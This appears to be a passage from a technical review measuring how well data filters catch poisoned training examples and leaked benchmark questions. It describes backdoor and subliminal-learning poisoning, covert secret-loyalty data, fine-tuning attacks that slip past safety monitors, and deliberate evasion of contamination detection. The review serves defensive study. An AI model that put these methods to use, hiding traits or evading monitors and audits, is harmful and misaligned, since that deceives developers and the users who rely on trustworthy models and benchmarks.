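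At the average recall of 98.4%, an attacker has to plant about 60 times as many poisoned examples as must survive the filter. At 12.7% recall, the attacker has to plant only about 15% more than must survive. Worst-case recall is at most 12.7% and might be lower, because the researchers modified only 3 of the 19 attacks and tried seven variants of each, so a more persistent attacker might get more examples through.

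### Changes in the dataset that also reduced recall

Recall could fall sharply even when the attack did not adapt to the filter. In the main test, BadCLIP++ examples made up about 0.3% of the data, and the filter caught all of them. The researchers then drew new samples of clean and poisoned examples to test different poison rates. At each of the four nonzero rates below 5%, the filter removed 10% of the dataset but caught none of the BadCLIP++ poison, whereas removing 10% at random would have caught about a tenth of it.

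A higher poison rate did not always make the poison easier for the filter to catch. At a 20% poison rate, the filter caught all the BadCLIP++ examples. But on Concept-Guided Backdoor, an attack on image captioning, its recall fell from 100% at a 10% poison rate to 3.4% at 20%.

Mixing attacks also changed the result. In a dataset with equal amounts of BadCLIP++ and a simpler attack, Patch Backdoor, the filter caught all of BadCLIP++ and 4.7% of Patch Backdoor. When the researchers added two more attacks and kept the total amount of poison the same, it caught Patch Backdoor and the two additions but less than 1% of BadCLIP++. The filter selects a single suspicious set, which may leave out some of the attacks present. Recall for such a filter can depend on whether the tester plants several types of poison in one run or each type separately, so the tester should do both.

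The choice of encoder had an even larger effect. The headline figures come from one version of CLIP, a widely used image-text model. The researchers repeated the detection tests with four other encoders, keeping all other settings the same. Averaging their figures over the 19 attacks gives recall of 67%, 72%, 63% and 28%. On BadCLIP++, recall was 100% with one of these encoders and 1% with another. The original encoder may be better for detection, or the settings may happen to suit it. Either way, a developer who changes the encoder has to measure recall again.

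On poison-free data, the filter removed 5% to 10% of each single-source dataset and 20% of a mixture. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, compared with 5% when CC3M was filtered on its own. The filter always removes some data because it falls back on removing the top 1% when no cut-off gives enough contrast.

### Fine-tuning examples that look ordinary

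A filter can have low recall even on poison that isn't adaptive. The attack in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* includes no special steps to avoid filters. A contributor submits exchanges in which a user asks for a question on some topic, such as quadratic equations, and the reply is a normal question on that topic. Fine-tuning on these exchanges makes the model more likely to reproduce questions that other contributors submitted. With 100 such exchanges among 5,140 training examples, an outsider could extract 8.4% of other contributors' questions almost word for word from one 14-billion-parameter model, up from 2.4%.

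In the filter tests described earlier, five of the nine combinations of anomaly detector (CVDD, DATE or SIK) and input caught nothing. The researchers set each detector to flag 2% of the texts, which was about the true share of poison, a figure a developer would not normally know. Among the detectors run on responses, CVDD did best, with a recall of 38.8% at a false positive rate of about 1.3%. It may have caught poisoned responses because they were questions, which are unusual replies in a dataset of worked solutions.

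DATE's 40% recall on instructions was the highest, but it probably represents only two detections out of five. The 100 poisoned exchanges covered only five topics, and the researchers removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, which probably left five distinct poisoned instructions. The reported precision of 2% also implies about two correct detections among the roughly 100 flagged texts. Removing duplicates may have hidden the clearest sign of this poison, that so many exchanges shared the same few instructions.

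A language-model judge assessed each example for relevance to the task, responsiveness, safety, privacy and respect for safeguards. It caught 4.1% of the poison, and 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poison. About 1.9% of randomly picked examples would have been poison, so the judge did no better than chance. Each poisoned exchange is relevant, responsive and safe, and the judge's criteria didn't cover the combined effect of many such exchanges.

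Even CVDD would probably not have stopped the attack. Removing 38.8% of 100 poisoned exchanges leaves about 60, and in a separate experiment on the same model, 50 were enough to raise the extraction rate to 8.8%. A threshold that flagged more exchanges might have removed enough of the poison, but the published figures cover only one threshold for each detector.

### A monitor scored by precision

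Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report more encouraging results for a language model that reads training data. They studied secret loyalties, in which a model covertly advances a particular person's or group's interests. Their poisoned conversations taught a model to encourage extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only with users whose views already inclined them toward such actions. They mixed these conversations with ordinary ones at three rates.

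Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each mixture on how concerning they were, from 1 to 5. Precision here is the share of conversations rated 5 that were poison. Recall would be the share of all the poison in the sample that was rated 5, so it would also count the poisoned conversations rated 4 or lower. If five of seven top-rated conversations are poison, precision is 71% whether the sample contains 5 poisoned conversations or 50, but recall is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second.

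A random sample of 100 conversations from a mixture with 12.5% poison should contain about 12 or 13 poisoned ones.

| Poison rate | Top-rated | Poison among them | Precision | Expected poison in sample | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 12.5 | 40% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 6.3 | 48% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 3.1 | 32% |

If the samples were typical, the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poison. The samples are too small for a more exact estimate, and even the precision of 71% has a 95% interval from 36% to 92%. Recall also depends on what counts as poison. The training data included conversations in which the model refuses, to teach it when not to show the loyalty. If those count as poison, a monitor looking for alarming content would probably miss most of them, and recall on the harmful conversations alone would be higher.

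Lamerton and Roger note that precision falls as the poison becomes rarer. Rarity alone could explain this, because with recall fixed at 40% and the false positive rate at 2.2%, precision would be 72%, 55% and 37% at the three poison rates, close to the reported figures. At a poison rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 2%.

A monitor with 40% recall would do little as a filter, because the attacker could offset the removals by planting two-thirds more poisoned data. It is more useful for detecting that a dataset contains poison. At a 12.5% poison rate, a sample of 100 conversations would almost certainly include at least one poisoned conversation with the top rating. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 4%, so the developer would have to screen far more of the data.

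This attack may need too much poison to stay that rare. The models showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of test conversations designed to bring it out, after about 48,000 exposures to poisoned conversations in training. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase took fewer than 900 examples in the same type of model. But Lamerton and Roger caution that other attacks, including *Phantom Transfer*, may contain no suspicious text for a monitor to detect.

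## Poison that leaves no visible mark in single examples

The filters discussed so far look for something odd in an example or in a group of similar examples. They have little to find when an attack spreads a slight tendency over thousands of ordinary examples. In that case, recall is a poor guide to how well a filter protects the model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's trait from training data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model with an instilled trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too.

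A teacher model can also pass an ability to a student through training data unrelated to that ability. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions. Fine-tuning a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

One proposed explanation is that models link words to unrelated tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raises the probability of "087". A teacher model with a preference for owls would then write certain numbers slightly more often, though no single sequence would reveal this. A student model that learned to write those numbers would shift towards the same preference.

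*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, and that the teacher and student must start from the same weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, finds that the two models need not share starting weights, a pretraining corpus, size or architecture. Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

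Subliminal learning makes it harder to define a poisoned example. One poisoned dataset in *Phantom Transfer* contains a request for the capital of Spain, with the answer "Madrid". The example is poison because an attacker supplied it to change the model, but an honest supplier could have written the same text.

This overlap limits every filter that judges examples one at a time. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of poisoned examples that are identical to *x*, and *C*(*x*) the share of clean ones. Then

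recall − false positive rate ≤ ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *C*(*x*)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, used earlier to compare planted and native corruptions. If it is 0.1, no filter with a 5% false positive rate can have a recall above 15%.

### The same filters on known and new poison

*Phantom Transfer*, first released in February 2026 and later revised, adapted subliminal learning to Alpaca, a standard set of 52,000 everyday requests. Its poisoned data consists of short, ordinary-looking answers from a model that tends to favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. A model trained on these answers becomes concise, as the data appears intended to teach, but also tends to name the target as its favourite religion, leader, president or country.

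The researchers tested two main filters. One removes examples containing words that are unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset, and the other is a language-model judge. Each had a basic setting, for a defender who suspects poison but does not know the method or target, and a setting for a fully informed defender.

In the basic setting, the word filter used ordinary Alpaca answers as its reference. The judge read up to 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, then checked every example against them. The fully informed setting gave the filter and the judge information that few real defenders would have. The word filter's reference was a clean version of the same dataset, so the poison was the only difference. The judge received a description of the attack, the target and the signs to look for.

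To check that the filters worked at all, the researchers first ran them on known attacks. These included reconstructions of two attacks that hide information in harmless-looking replies, both from *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025).

| Known attack | Setting | Recall of word filter | Recall of judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with the trigger "BadMagick" | Basic | 100% | 100% |
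| Data that gives a model a Hitler persona | Fully informed | 100% | 100% |
| Data about Israeli dishes | Fully informed | 0% | 100% |
| Two attacks from Davies and colleagues | Fully informed | Not tested | 100% |

On the new poison, neither filter's recall exceeded 6% in either setting. The table below also shows how often the attack succeeded after training on the data each defence left. Success is the share of 50 questions about the model's favourites that the model answered with the target. Each figure averages 16 training runs, one for each combination of four targets and four student models, all on data from the same teacher.

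| Defence | Recall, by target | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | About 10% | 56% |
| Word filter, basic | 4.1% to 5.1% | 52% |
| Word filter, fully informed | 4.3% to 5.4% | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 0.1% to 1.2% | 53% |
| Judge, fully informed | 1.4% to 5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 0% | 36% |

On clean data, the basic word filter removed 3.6% of the examples and the basic judge removed 7.8%. The word filter was therefore only slightly more likely to remove a poisoned example than a clean one, and the judge was more likely to remove a clean one. Removing 10% of the data at random caught a larger share of the poisoned examples than any of the filters did.

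The judge's recall is low partly because the researchers had used the same judge model to make sure the poison was covert. An attacker could do that too, so this is a reasonable test against an adaptive attack. It doesn't show how well the judge would catch poison that nobody had screened.

### What the defences changed

After training on clean data, models named the target less than 1% of the time, so all the defences left most of the attack's effect in place. Small differences between the defences mean little, because the researchers trained only one model for each combination. For example, one student model named Stalin 2% of the time with no defence and 35% after random removal, though there is no obvious reason why removing examples at random would strengthen the attack.

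Random removal controls for the loss of data. With the fully informed judge, the average success rate was 8 points lower than with random removal but only 3 points lower than with no defence, so the judge's effect was probably small. Paraphrasing had a clearer effect, with a lower success rate than random removal in 15 of the 16 combinations. For Reagan with GPT-4.1 Mini as the student, the success rate was 24% after paraphrasing and 78% after random removal. The exception was the United Kingdom with the same student, where it was 52% after paraphrasing and 36% after random removal.

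Paraphrasing weakened the attack but did not stop it, so some of the signal must survive a change of wording. *Phantom Transfer* suggests that different models learn similar associations in pretraining between a target and subtle habits of wording and framing. This would also explain why data from Google's Gemma 3 affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers have not identified which features carry the signal.

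They also tested five other filters with GPT-4.1 Mini as the student. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two other outlier detectors left attack success rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth filter was a classifier trained on real poison for the same four targets, which an ordinary defender would not have. It labelled each example as clean or as favouring one of the four targets. Its reported accuracy was about 30% in the main text and 40% in the appendix, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with this classifier reduced the success rate to 0% for Stalin, but left it at 34% for Catholicism, 56% for Reagan and 36% for the United Kingdom.

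The four targets may make the attack look more reliable than it is. In a separate experiment with 30 public figures and 10,000 examples for each, success rose by more than 10 percentage points for only 5 figures in the smallest student model, 6 in the middle one and 10 in the largest. It did not rise for Pablo Picasso or George Orwell in any of the three models. A tester who planted poison for only one target could therefore attribute a weak attack's failure to the filter.

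The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot them. Unless stated otherwise, the datasets were entirely poisoned. That could happen if a developer took a whole dataset from one hostile supplier, but most attackers would control only part of the data.

### Why recall misleads

The strength of the attack depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. In tests with Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. *Insider Training*, an earlier preprint by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, also found that success rose with the percentage of poison. Souly and colleagues, however, found that pretraining backdoors required a near-constant number of poisoned documents.

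A developer therefore needs to know what a filter does to the percentage of poison. If the share of poison is *p*, recall is *r* and the false positive rate is *f*, the share after filtering is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

When a filter's recall equals its false positive rate, filtering does not change the poisoned share of the data. If 40% of the data is poisoned, a filter with 6% recall and a 3.6% false positive rate lowers that share only to 39.4%. Halving it to 20% would require 62.5% recall, even with no false positives.

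If the whole dataset is poisoned, *p* is 1 whatever the filter's recall, since every remaining example is poisoned. Removing 90% of the examples may weaken the effect because the model trains on fewer poisoned examples, but the rest can still be enough to influence it. When the requests left the teacher the most freedom in its answers, 5,000 poisoned examples made a student name Catholicism more than half the time.

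The number of surviving examples doesn't reliably predict whether an attack succeeds either. The classifier left 9,346 examples in the Stalin dataset, where the attack failed, but only 4,266 in the United Kingdom dataset, where it succeeded 36% of the time. The classifier may have removed the examples with the strongest signal from the Stalin dataset but not from the United Kingdom one, though chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

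Paraphrasing reduced the attack's success more than either main filter, even though it removes no examples and so has zero recall. A developer comparing defences by recall would have rejected the most effective one.

A better measure is the effect left after training. Let *S* be the attack success rate after a defence, *S*₀ the rate after training on clean data, and *S*ᵣ the rate after random removal. The share of the effect that remains is

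(*S* − *S*₀) / (*S*ᵣ − *S*₀)

This is about 64% for paraphrasing and about 86% for the fully informed judge. Both figures are approximate because the control always removed 10% of the examples, regardless of how many the filter removed. The measurement also takes many training runs, because a single pair of models may differ by chance.

A tester who plants poison knows which behaviour to look for in the trained model, but a developer dealing with native poison has to search for an unknown one. *Phantom Transfer* used a judge to read models' answers to direct questions, such as where their loyalty lay. The judge flagged every evaluation of models with the ordinary pro-Reagan poison as suspicious, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. When the behaviour depended on a trigger, the rate ranged from 0% to 80% across four student models, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned model. An audit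 after training can therefore miss the effect as well.

### Theoretical limits on detection

Davies and colleagues argue that some attacks can get past any filter that judges examples one at a time. In the case they consider, the attacker is a customer of a service that lets people fine-tune a model on their own data and then use it. The attacker wants answers that the original model would refuse to give.

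The argument assumes that the provider allows harmless requests that happen to contain harmful text, such as a request to classify that text, and that the model has several natural ways of answering them. Fine-tuning can then give the choice between these answers a hidden meaning. The original model might have given any of the same answers, so a filter that accepts the model's ordinary exchanges has to accept these too. The hidden meaning exists only in how the answers relate to the requests across many exchanges.

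In experiments, GPT-4o correctly answered 98.4% of new harmful multiple-choice questions after one such attack. Adding a monitor for policy violations and another for suspicious exchanges reduced this only to 96.7%. On the same questions, the monitors blocked about two thirds of the exchanges from older attacks that used ciphers or simple codes.

*Phantom Transfer* reports perfect recall on these attacks, but its judge had the attacker's codebook, and the clean examples were plain multiple-choice questions in a different format. The result therefore doesn't refute the argument. A fairer test of false positives would include honest exchanges that look the same as the poisoned ones. Davies and colleagues limit their claim to filters that examine each example separately and keep no record of the others.

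Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, raise a problem that also affects filters with access to the whole dataset. They added hats to photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, so that a model learned to classify other animals with hats as cats. The labels were correct, and cats sometimes wear hats in real photographs. A filter cannot distinguish this backdoor from a natural pattern without information about how many such photographs to expect. Some natural patterns also work as triggers. For example, adding a tennis ball to an image makes a classifier trained on unpoisoned ImageNet data likely to label it "tennis ball".

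Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor filter relies on assumptions about the clean data or the attack. Theirs is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. If *g*(*k*) is the model's average output for the attacker's label on examples with the trigger, after training on *k* other such examples, the trigger's strength is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

This ties detection to the attack's success, because the backdoor works only if the output rises somewhere. If a natural feature were stronger than the backdoor's trigger, it would make a better trigger.

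They tested the assumption in eight settings on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each to estimate the effect of individual examples. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly in seven settings but poorly in the eighth. The eighth dataset held so many poisoned examples that one more made no difference to the model, so the estimated strength was almost zero. The separation became almost perfect when they trained on smaller samples of the data. The same problem could arise with poison spread through a whole dataset, where removing any one example may change nothing even though the examples together change the model.

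Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*. They argue that a successful attack must leave a statistically detectable difference between the poisoned dataset and the clean one. Their proof concerns triggers in classification data with a fixed set of labels. It assumes that the order of the clean examples carries no information and that the developer can compare the suspect data with a source that was once clean. Its definition of a successful attack does not cover attacks that add examples instead of altering existing ones.

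Their test takes an input and asks how plausible each label is according to each dataset. The plausibility of a label is its p-value, the share of examples in the dataset that fit at least as badly as the input would with that label. The test then computes

max over labels *y* of min(*p*₁(*y*), *p*₂(*y*))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the p-values from the two datasets. Suppose the input is a picture of a horse with the trigger, which makes a poisoned model answer "dog". The clean data might give "horse" a p-value of 0.60 and "dog" 0.01, while the poisoned data gives them 0.02 and 0.50. The smaller values are 0.02 for "horse" and 0.01 for "dog", so the result is 0.02, and no label is plausible according to both datasets. With two independent clean datasets and a threshold of 0.05, the correct label would be plausible in both at least 90% of the time.

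The test is guaranteed only to do better than guessing. In experiments on two image collections, its miss rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's on one and 0.5 points lower on the other.

### Whether the results conflict

| Result | What the filter can use | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | One example at a time | Varied natural answers, and harmless requests that may contain harmful text | Some attacks get past every such filter |
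| Khaddaj and colleagues | The whole suspect dataset | No knowledge of how clean data or the attack is structured | A trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | The suspect dataset and a clean source | Labelled data, altered examples with a trigger, and clean examples in no particular order | An effective attack is statistically detectable |

The results are compatible because the defender has different information in each. In the hat example, a developer could see that hats had become more common on cats by comparing the altered dataset with a clean source, such as the original photographs, but not from the altered dataset alone.

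A difference too small to identify individual poisoned answers can still be detectable across a large dataset. Suppose a harmless phrase appears in 5% of clean answers and 6% of poisoned ones. Removing every answer with the phrase gives a recall of 6% at a false positive rate of 5%, which is nearly useless. But 10,000 clean answers would contain the phrase about 500 times, with a standard deviation of 22, while 10,000 poisoned answers would contain it about 600 times. A developer who knew the clean rate could be confident that the second dataset was unusual.

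Detection gets harder when only part of the data is poisoned. If 10% is poisoned, the expected count is 510, well within ordinary variation, and the developer would need about a million answers to reach the same confidence. The developer also has to know which phrase to count, since a search through thousands of phrases will turn up some large differences by chance.

The detectability proof does not cover *Phantom Transfer*, because the paper's data is free text without a fixed set of labels and its main attack has no trigger. Its fully informed word filter did have access to a clean dataset, but it compared only the frequencies of single words and had to pick out individual examples. The classifier's above-chance accuracy indicates that the datasets do differ. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also cites work that recovered a teacher's hidden trait from the training data the teacher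 had produced. Neither result provides a practical filter, but they suggest that a developer might recognise a poisoned source without being able to identify its poisoned examples.

The developer could then reject the whole source. To measure how well this works, a tester would plant entire poisoned sources among clean ones and count how many the developer rejects. Testers would not have to make their own poisoned datasets, because *Phantom Transfer* released its datasets and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained another model on three of them. But each source counts as only one observation, so rejecting all of 20 independent poisoned sources would show, with 95% confidence, only that the miss rate for sources like them is below about 14%.

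## Filters that remove leaked test questions

A developer searching for contamination usually has an advantage over one searching for poison, because the test questions are available. The filter can compare each training example with a list of them. But it can only find questions from the benchmarks on its list, and it may miss reworded questions. *K2-Horizon*, for example, describes removing matches for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, so leaked questions from other benchmarks would have stayed in the data.

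### Matching strings

A filter first normalises the text by removing differences that should not affect the comparison. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes an audit that converts equivalent Unicode characters to one form, strips punctuation and splits the text at spaces. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), on a model that proves theorems in the formal language Lean, describes a more specialised version. It also removes comments and proofs and replaces each theorem's name with a placeholder, so that two copies match even if the theorem has been renamed.

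The filter then looks for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a training document shares with a test question. For example, GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, contains a 52-word question about a woman called Janet who sells her ducks' eggs. The question has 40 overlapping runs of 13 words. A 13-gram filter stores all 40 and checks whether any of them occurs in a training document. A web page that quotes the whole question contains all 40. If one word in the middle were different, 13 runs would no longer match, but the other 27 would, and the filter would still find the page.

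*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a paraphrase of this question with the same facts and answer.

| Version | First 13 words, in lower case and without punctuation |
|---|---|
| Original | janets ducks lay 16 eggs per day she eats three for breakfast every |
| Paraphrase | janets ducks produce 16 eggs each day she consumes three of them for |

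The match breaks at the third word, where "lay" has become "produce", and again at "each" and "consumes". No run of 13 words matches. The longest runs the two versions share are four words long, such as "at the farmers market". A filter would have to search for four-word runs to connect them, and would then also flag many pages about farmers' markets. A search for shared runs of 50 characters, the rule OpenAI used for GPT-4, fails too, because the longest shared run has about 25.

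A 13-gram filter can miss very short questions even when the training data contains exact copies. For example, the MATH question about how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11 has only nine words, so it contains no 13-gram. The filter can catch it only if it includes some of the surrounding text or has a separate rule for short questions.

Shorter n-grams catch more leaked questions but also cause more false matches. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that share a long run of text because both offer the same four combinations of "true" and "false" as answers. *K2-Horizon* reports requiring a run of 8 shared tokens for questions, instead of its tool's default of 5. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a paper on a small language model, describes a filter with a second condition. After finding a shared 13-gram, the filter looks for the longest sequence of tokens that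 both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and removes the example only if the resulting overlap ratio is at least 0.60. A second condition like this reduces false positives, but it can also lower recall and cannot raise it.

### Searching by meaning and judging the candidates

A filter can look for paraphrases by comparing embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The two versions of the duck question should score high, but a different question about selling eggs might too.

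Choosing a similarity threshold is difficult. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 might work for abstract algebra but would miss rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 would produce many false positives in algebra. When Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model check similar pairs from the Olmo 3 data, between 60% and 85% of those with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. A filter set at 0.8 would therefore discard some clean examples and still miss duplicates below the threshold. Some developers accept these errors. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) records that Nvidia used an embedding model to remove examples too similar to questions from four coding benchmarks.

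Other developers use embeddings only to shortlist pairs for a language-model judge. The judge can detect that both versions of the duck question describe the same calculation, but it cannot check every pair. The removal figures in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* imply about 23 million training samples and 30,000 test questions, or roughly 700 billion pairs. They also imply that the judge checked at least 700,000 or so of those pairs, or about one in a million at the low end.

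The length of the shortlist limits recall because the judge never receives the pairs that the search misses. For each test question, Yang and colleagues send the *k* most similar training examples to the judge. In some of their searches *k* is 1, so the method can find at most one leaked copy of each question. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 28.4% of problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, had a duplicate as their closest match. When they checked 100 matches per problem in each dataset, the share with at least one duplicate rose to 75.9%. Checking only the closest match would have missed more than 60% of the affected problems.

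### Why contamination is easier to plant

A tester can create contamination from the real test questions, whereas creating poison requires guessing what behaviour an attacker wants and then training a model to confirm that the poison works. A language model can turn each test question into a paraphrase, a translation, a worked solution or the same problem with different numbers. The tester then plants these variants and measures the filter's recall on each type, following the protocol described earlier.

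Six variants of each question in a 500-question test give 3,000 planted examples. Results for variants of the same question are not independent, because a question with unusual vocabulary may be easy to find in every form. The tester also has to check the variants, because a paraphrase that accidentally changes the question's meaning may no longer count as a leaked test question, in which case keeping it is not a filter error.

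The tester still doesn't know how common each type is in real data, so there are no reliable weights for combining the separate recall figures. In *K2-Horizon*, about 172,000 of the 197,149 matches that the filter found (87%) were near-exact copies. This percentage is a poor guide to the true mix because the filter could not find paraphrases or translations.

Spiesberger and colleagues used a search that could find paraphrases as well as exact copies, and the mix of the two varied by benchmark. For ZebraLogic, they found many exact copies and few reworded ones. For MBPP, every question had at least one duplicate that shared its content but not its wording. For MuSR, which tests reasoning over short stories, they found no duplicates in the post-training data or in their 1% sample of the pretraining data. Weights estimated from one benchmark could therefore be badly wrong for another.

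### The 2023 tests on rephrased questions

Yang and colleagues compared the main kinds of filter on rephrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For each of three subjects, they made 100 pairs of a test question and its rephrased version, and 100 random pairs. They scored each filter by F1, which combines precision and recall. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the three subjects, and "Exact copies" refers to the same test with the original questions in place of the rephrased ones.

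| Filter | Exact copies | English paraphrases | Chinese translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-gram match | 0.816 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, mainly English | 0.980 to 0.995 | 0.805 to 0.985 | 0 to 0.179 |
| Embeddings, multilingual | 0.939 to 1 | 0.111 to 0.985 | 0.939 to 1 |
| Embedding search and language-model judge | 1 | 0.940 to 0.970 | 0.950 to 0.990 |

When a detector such as n-gram overlap still recognised a rephrased question, the researchers asked the language model for another version, so a string matcher was almost certain to fail. The zeros for the 10-gram filter therefore do not show how often an ordinary paraphrase escapes string matching. To measure recall on ordinary paraphrases, a tester should keep the first version of each rephrased question, whether or not the filter catches it.

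F1 also combines missed leaks and false positives into one score. The 10-gram filter scored 0.816 on exact copies of US history questions. If it caught all 100 copies, it must also have flagged 45 of the 100 random pairs. According to Yang and colleagues, the judge made no false positives on MMLU. Its scores on paraphrases and translations therefore correspond to recall of about 89% to 98%.

The ranking was similar on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming tasks. The judge scored at least 0.974 on solutions rewritten in Python, C or JavaScript, while the 10-gram filter scored zero. One embedding filter scored 0.903 on rewritten Python but only 0.438 on C, so a tester who planted only Python solutions would have overestimated how well that filter finds leaked code in other languages.

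Rephrased test questions that a filter misses can greatly inflate benchmark scores. Yang and colleagues trained models from Meta's Llama 2 family on rephrased test sets. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. A related coding model rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0% at the time. These gains are closer to a maximum than to what accidental leakage would cause, because the models trained directly on the rephrased tests, with 16 passes through the MMLU questions.

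They also ran the judge on samples from three public pretraining datasets and found rephrased versions of between 8% and 19% of the HumanEval tasks. CodeAlpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset written by a language model, contained versions of 21 of the 164 tasks. The model that wrote it may have reproduced test questions from its own training data, so a dataset can become contaminated even when nobody copies from a benchmark.

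### When the developer is the one cheating

A developer who wants a higher score might deliberately train on test questions. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such malicious developers from negligent ones, who fail to remove leaked questions, and proactive ones, who take effective steps to remove them. It concludes from published descriptions that most developers at the time were probably negligent. A malicious developer has no reason to run a good filter, so in that case the filter is useful only to an outside auditor who can inspect the training data.

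The researchers fine-tuned Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, on ordinary instructions mixed with half the questions from each of four benchmarks. The leaked questions were exact copies, ordinary paraphrases or heavier rewrites. The table shows how often the judge from Yang and colleagues caught the reworded questions, and how much accuracy rose on the leaked half, averaged over the benchmarks.

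| Version in the training data | Caught by the judge | Gain after one exposure | Gain after five exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Not given | 22 points | 43 points |
| Ordinary paraphrases | Over 97% | 10 points | 15 points |
| Heavily rewritten | 12% to 50% | 4 points | 8 points |

An 8-gram filter caught less than 1% of the heavily rewritten questions. The judge's recall fell from over 97% to as low as 12%, though neither the judge nor the benchmark had changed. A tester who planted only ordinary paraphrases would have missed this drop.

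Rewriting the questions more heavily also made them less useful for cheating. The models in the last row still gained 4 to 8 points of accuracy, though they were trained only on versions that neither filter had flagged. Both filters therefore had zero recall on that training data by construction.

Leaking exact copies also raised accuracy on the half of each benchmark that had not leaked, by an average of 8 points after one exposure and 11 after five, although accuracy barely changed on MMLU. Developers sometimes correct for contamination by reporting a score on the clean questions only. In this experiment, that score would still have been too high on three of the four benchmarks. The formula used earlier to set a recall target assumes that a leak affects only the leaked questions, so it would also have understated the inflation.

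### Detectors that examine only the trained model

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's training data, so they have to test the model itself for signs of contamination. Detectors that do this cannot replace a filter, because they run after the model has already learned from the leaked questions. A detector also estimates whether the model was trained on a particular test question or benchmark, whereas a filter decides whether to remove a training example.

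Several of these methods look for test questions that the model predicts unusually well. Dekoninck and colleagues measured what share of leaked questions four of them caught at a false positive rate of 1%. The best caught 6.7% of exact copies the model had been trained on once and 21.2% of those it had been trained on five times. On ordinary paraphrases, none caught more than 1.6%, barely above the 1% that random guessing would catch.

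Another detector gives a whole benchmark a contamination score and flags scores above 0.85. On a model that had seen none of the test questions, the score ranged from 0.03 to 0.55, depending on the benchmark. It passed 0.85 in only one case, when the model had trained five times on exact copies of GSM8K questions. A lower threshold would have detected contamination on TruthfulQA, another of the four benchmarks, but contamination hardly changed the score on the other two.

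An outsider can also give the model the start of a test question and see whether it completes the rest. Yang and colleagues point out that a correct completion does not prove contamination, and that a model trained on paraphrases may not reproduce the original. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* similarly cautions that training data may be contaminated even if a probe finds no test questions in the model's output. Detectors that examine only the model are still useful as a second check. Nvidia used one called CoDeC alongside its data filter for the Nemotron 3.5 models.

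### Searching the web for test questions

String matching remains common partly because it works on very large datasets. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an index that makes 46 terabytes of text searchable and takes up 44% as much space as the text. They built it in 50 days on a single machine and used it to search three collections of web and other text for questions from 24 benchmarks.

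Their method does not require one long match. It cuts a test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and calculates

share found = pieces that appear in the collection / all pieces in the question

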